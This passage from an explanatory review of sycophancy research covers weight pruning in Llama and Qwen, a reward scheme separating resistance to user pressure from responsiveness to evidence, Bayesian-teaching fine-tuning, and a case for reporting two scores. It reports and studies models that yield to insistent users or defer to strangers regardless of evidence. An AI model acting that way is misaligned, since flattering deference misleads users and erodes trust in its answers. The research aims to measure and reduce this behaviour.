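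What pruning failed to do was teach Llama to distinguish between sources. Before pruning, an unsupported opinion from a user moved it almost as far as a reliable source did, and the same was true afterwards. A movement of 2.95 to 3.63 would be justified on a four-option question only if users were right about 86 to 93 percent of the time. (Qwen's figures are too extreme to interpret this way, since a log odds movement of 25 implies a likelihood ratio of about 70 billion.)

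The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Between 30 and 39 percent of the 1,000 chosen weights matched those chosen for sycophancy. For comparison, 70 to 85 percent matched when they selected weights for sycophancy again from fresh examples, and about 1 percent matched when they selected weights for factual recall. So the two behaviours share many of their most important weights, but most of the weights chosen for one were not chosen for the other, and it may be possible to change the behaviours separately.

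### Rewarding the two behaviours separately

One way to attempt this is to define the behaviours separately and reward both. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, wrote 800 groups of prompts, each with a question and two passages that support opposite answers. On universal basic income, for instance, one passage describes a Finnish trial with good results and the other cites research that such payments discourage work. The user then backs one side as a student, as an economist or as a Nobel laureate. The researchers define the two goals as follows:

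- **Pressure independence:** P(reply | pressure, passage, question) = P(reply | passage, question)
- **Evidence responsiveness:** P(reply | pressure, passage A, question) ≠ P(reply | pressure, passage B, question)

The first requires the user's opinion to have no effect, which is stricter than Bayes' rule. For example, an economist's view of basic income is some evidence, unless the passage already covers everything the economist knows. The second is very lenient, because any difference between the replies satisfies it, even if the passages move the model far too little or far too much.

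The reward compares each reply with the model's reply to the same passage without pressure. A small language model classifies whether the two replies agree or contradict each other. Three terms reward the model for not contradicting its unpressured reply, for agreeing with it, and for siding with the passage when the user opposes it. A fourth penalizes hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, and a fifth rewards correctness in mathematics and physics. Because the unpressured reply changes with the passage, a model can't get a high reward by always giving the same opinion.

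The clearest result comes from an outside test in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer, something the training had not included. Before training, five models followed such suggestions 69 to 80 percent of the time, and training reduced this by 16 to 17 percentage points in each. The test measures only resistance, so it doesn't show whether the trained models still accept good corrections.

The evidence that the trained models remained responsive comes from the researchers' own measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for how strongly replies to opposing passages contradict each other rose from 0.300 to 0.421. Leaving out the reward for resisting pressure increased sensitivity to pressure about fivefold but hardly changed this score. Leaving out the reward for siding with the passage lowered the score to 0.243 and hardly changed sensitivity to pressure. Taken at face value, these results would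 be good evidence that training can adjust the two behaviours independently.

The score is hard to trust. Mohsin and colleagues define it as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative, yet they report −0.775 for Llama-3.1-8B after the first stage of training. In an appendix, they describe the same score as a correlation and interpret another evidence measure in the opposite way to the main text. Their results therefore support the reduction in yielding fairly well, but not the claim that the models became more responsive to evidence.

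### Training on the guesses of an ideal updater

Another approach is to train models directly to make good updates. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, since published in *Nature Communications*), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule. The model must infer a user's preferences from their choices over several interactions. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

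Even when the right answers are available, a model can be trained on an ideal updater's guesses instead. Some of the guesses are wrong, but they show how much a given amount of evidence justifies. If a traveller picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the choice doesn't reveal whether they care more about price or time, so an ideal updater would still consider both possible. A model trained on the right answer would learn to name the traveller's real preference when nobody could know it yet.

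Qiu and colleagues report a large improvement and conclude that the models carried the skill over to new domains. However, inferring preferences from choices involves no false claims or pushback, so success at it doesn't show that a model will resist an insistent user.

Two experiments described earlier come closer to combining these goals. When Huang and colleagues trained small models to ignore relayed copies of old reports, the models also became more responsive to new observations, so in that artificial setting yielding decreased while updating increased. The BASIL fine-tuning was less successful. One version nearly eliminated a small Llama model's extra deference to the user but made it defer more to strangers.

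### Reporting two scores

A model can score well on a sycophancy test either because it weighs evidence well or because it no longer responds to anything users say. Developers who use this score alone to choose between training methods may unknowingly select for models that ignore evidence. Any test of whether a model keeps its answer when a user merely insists therefore needs a matching test of whether it responds to evidence, on questions where its initial confidence is similar.

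The second test also needs a standard for how far the model should move. Suppose an adviser is right 80 percent of the time on two-way questions, so their advice should move the model by 1.39 in log odds, while bare insistence should move it by almost nothing. The model actually moves by 2.8 after the advice and by 1.0 after insistence. One change to the model halves both movements, to 1.4 and 0.5. Another cuts them to 0.3 and 0.1. The second change gives the better sycophancy score, but the model then almost ignores good advice. The first brings the response to advice to almost exactly the right size, although it could appear as a loss in a count of changed answers.
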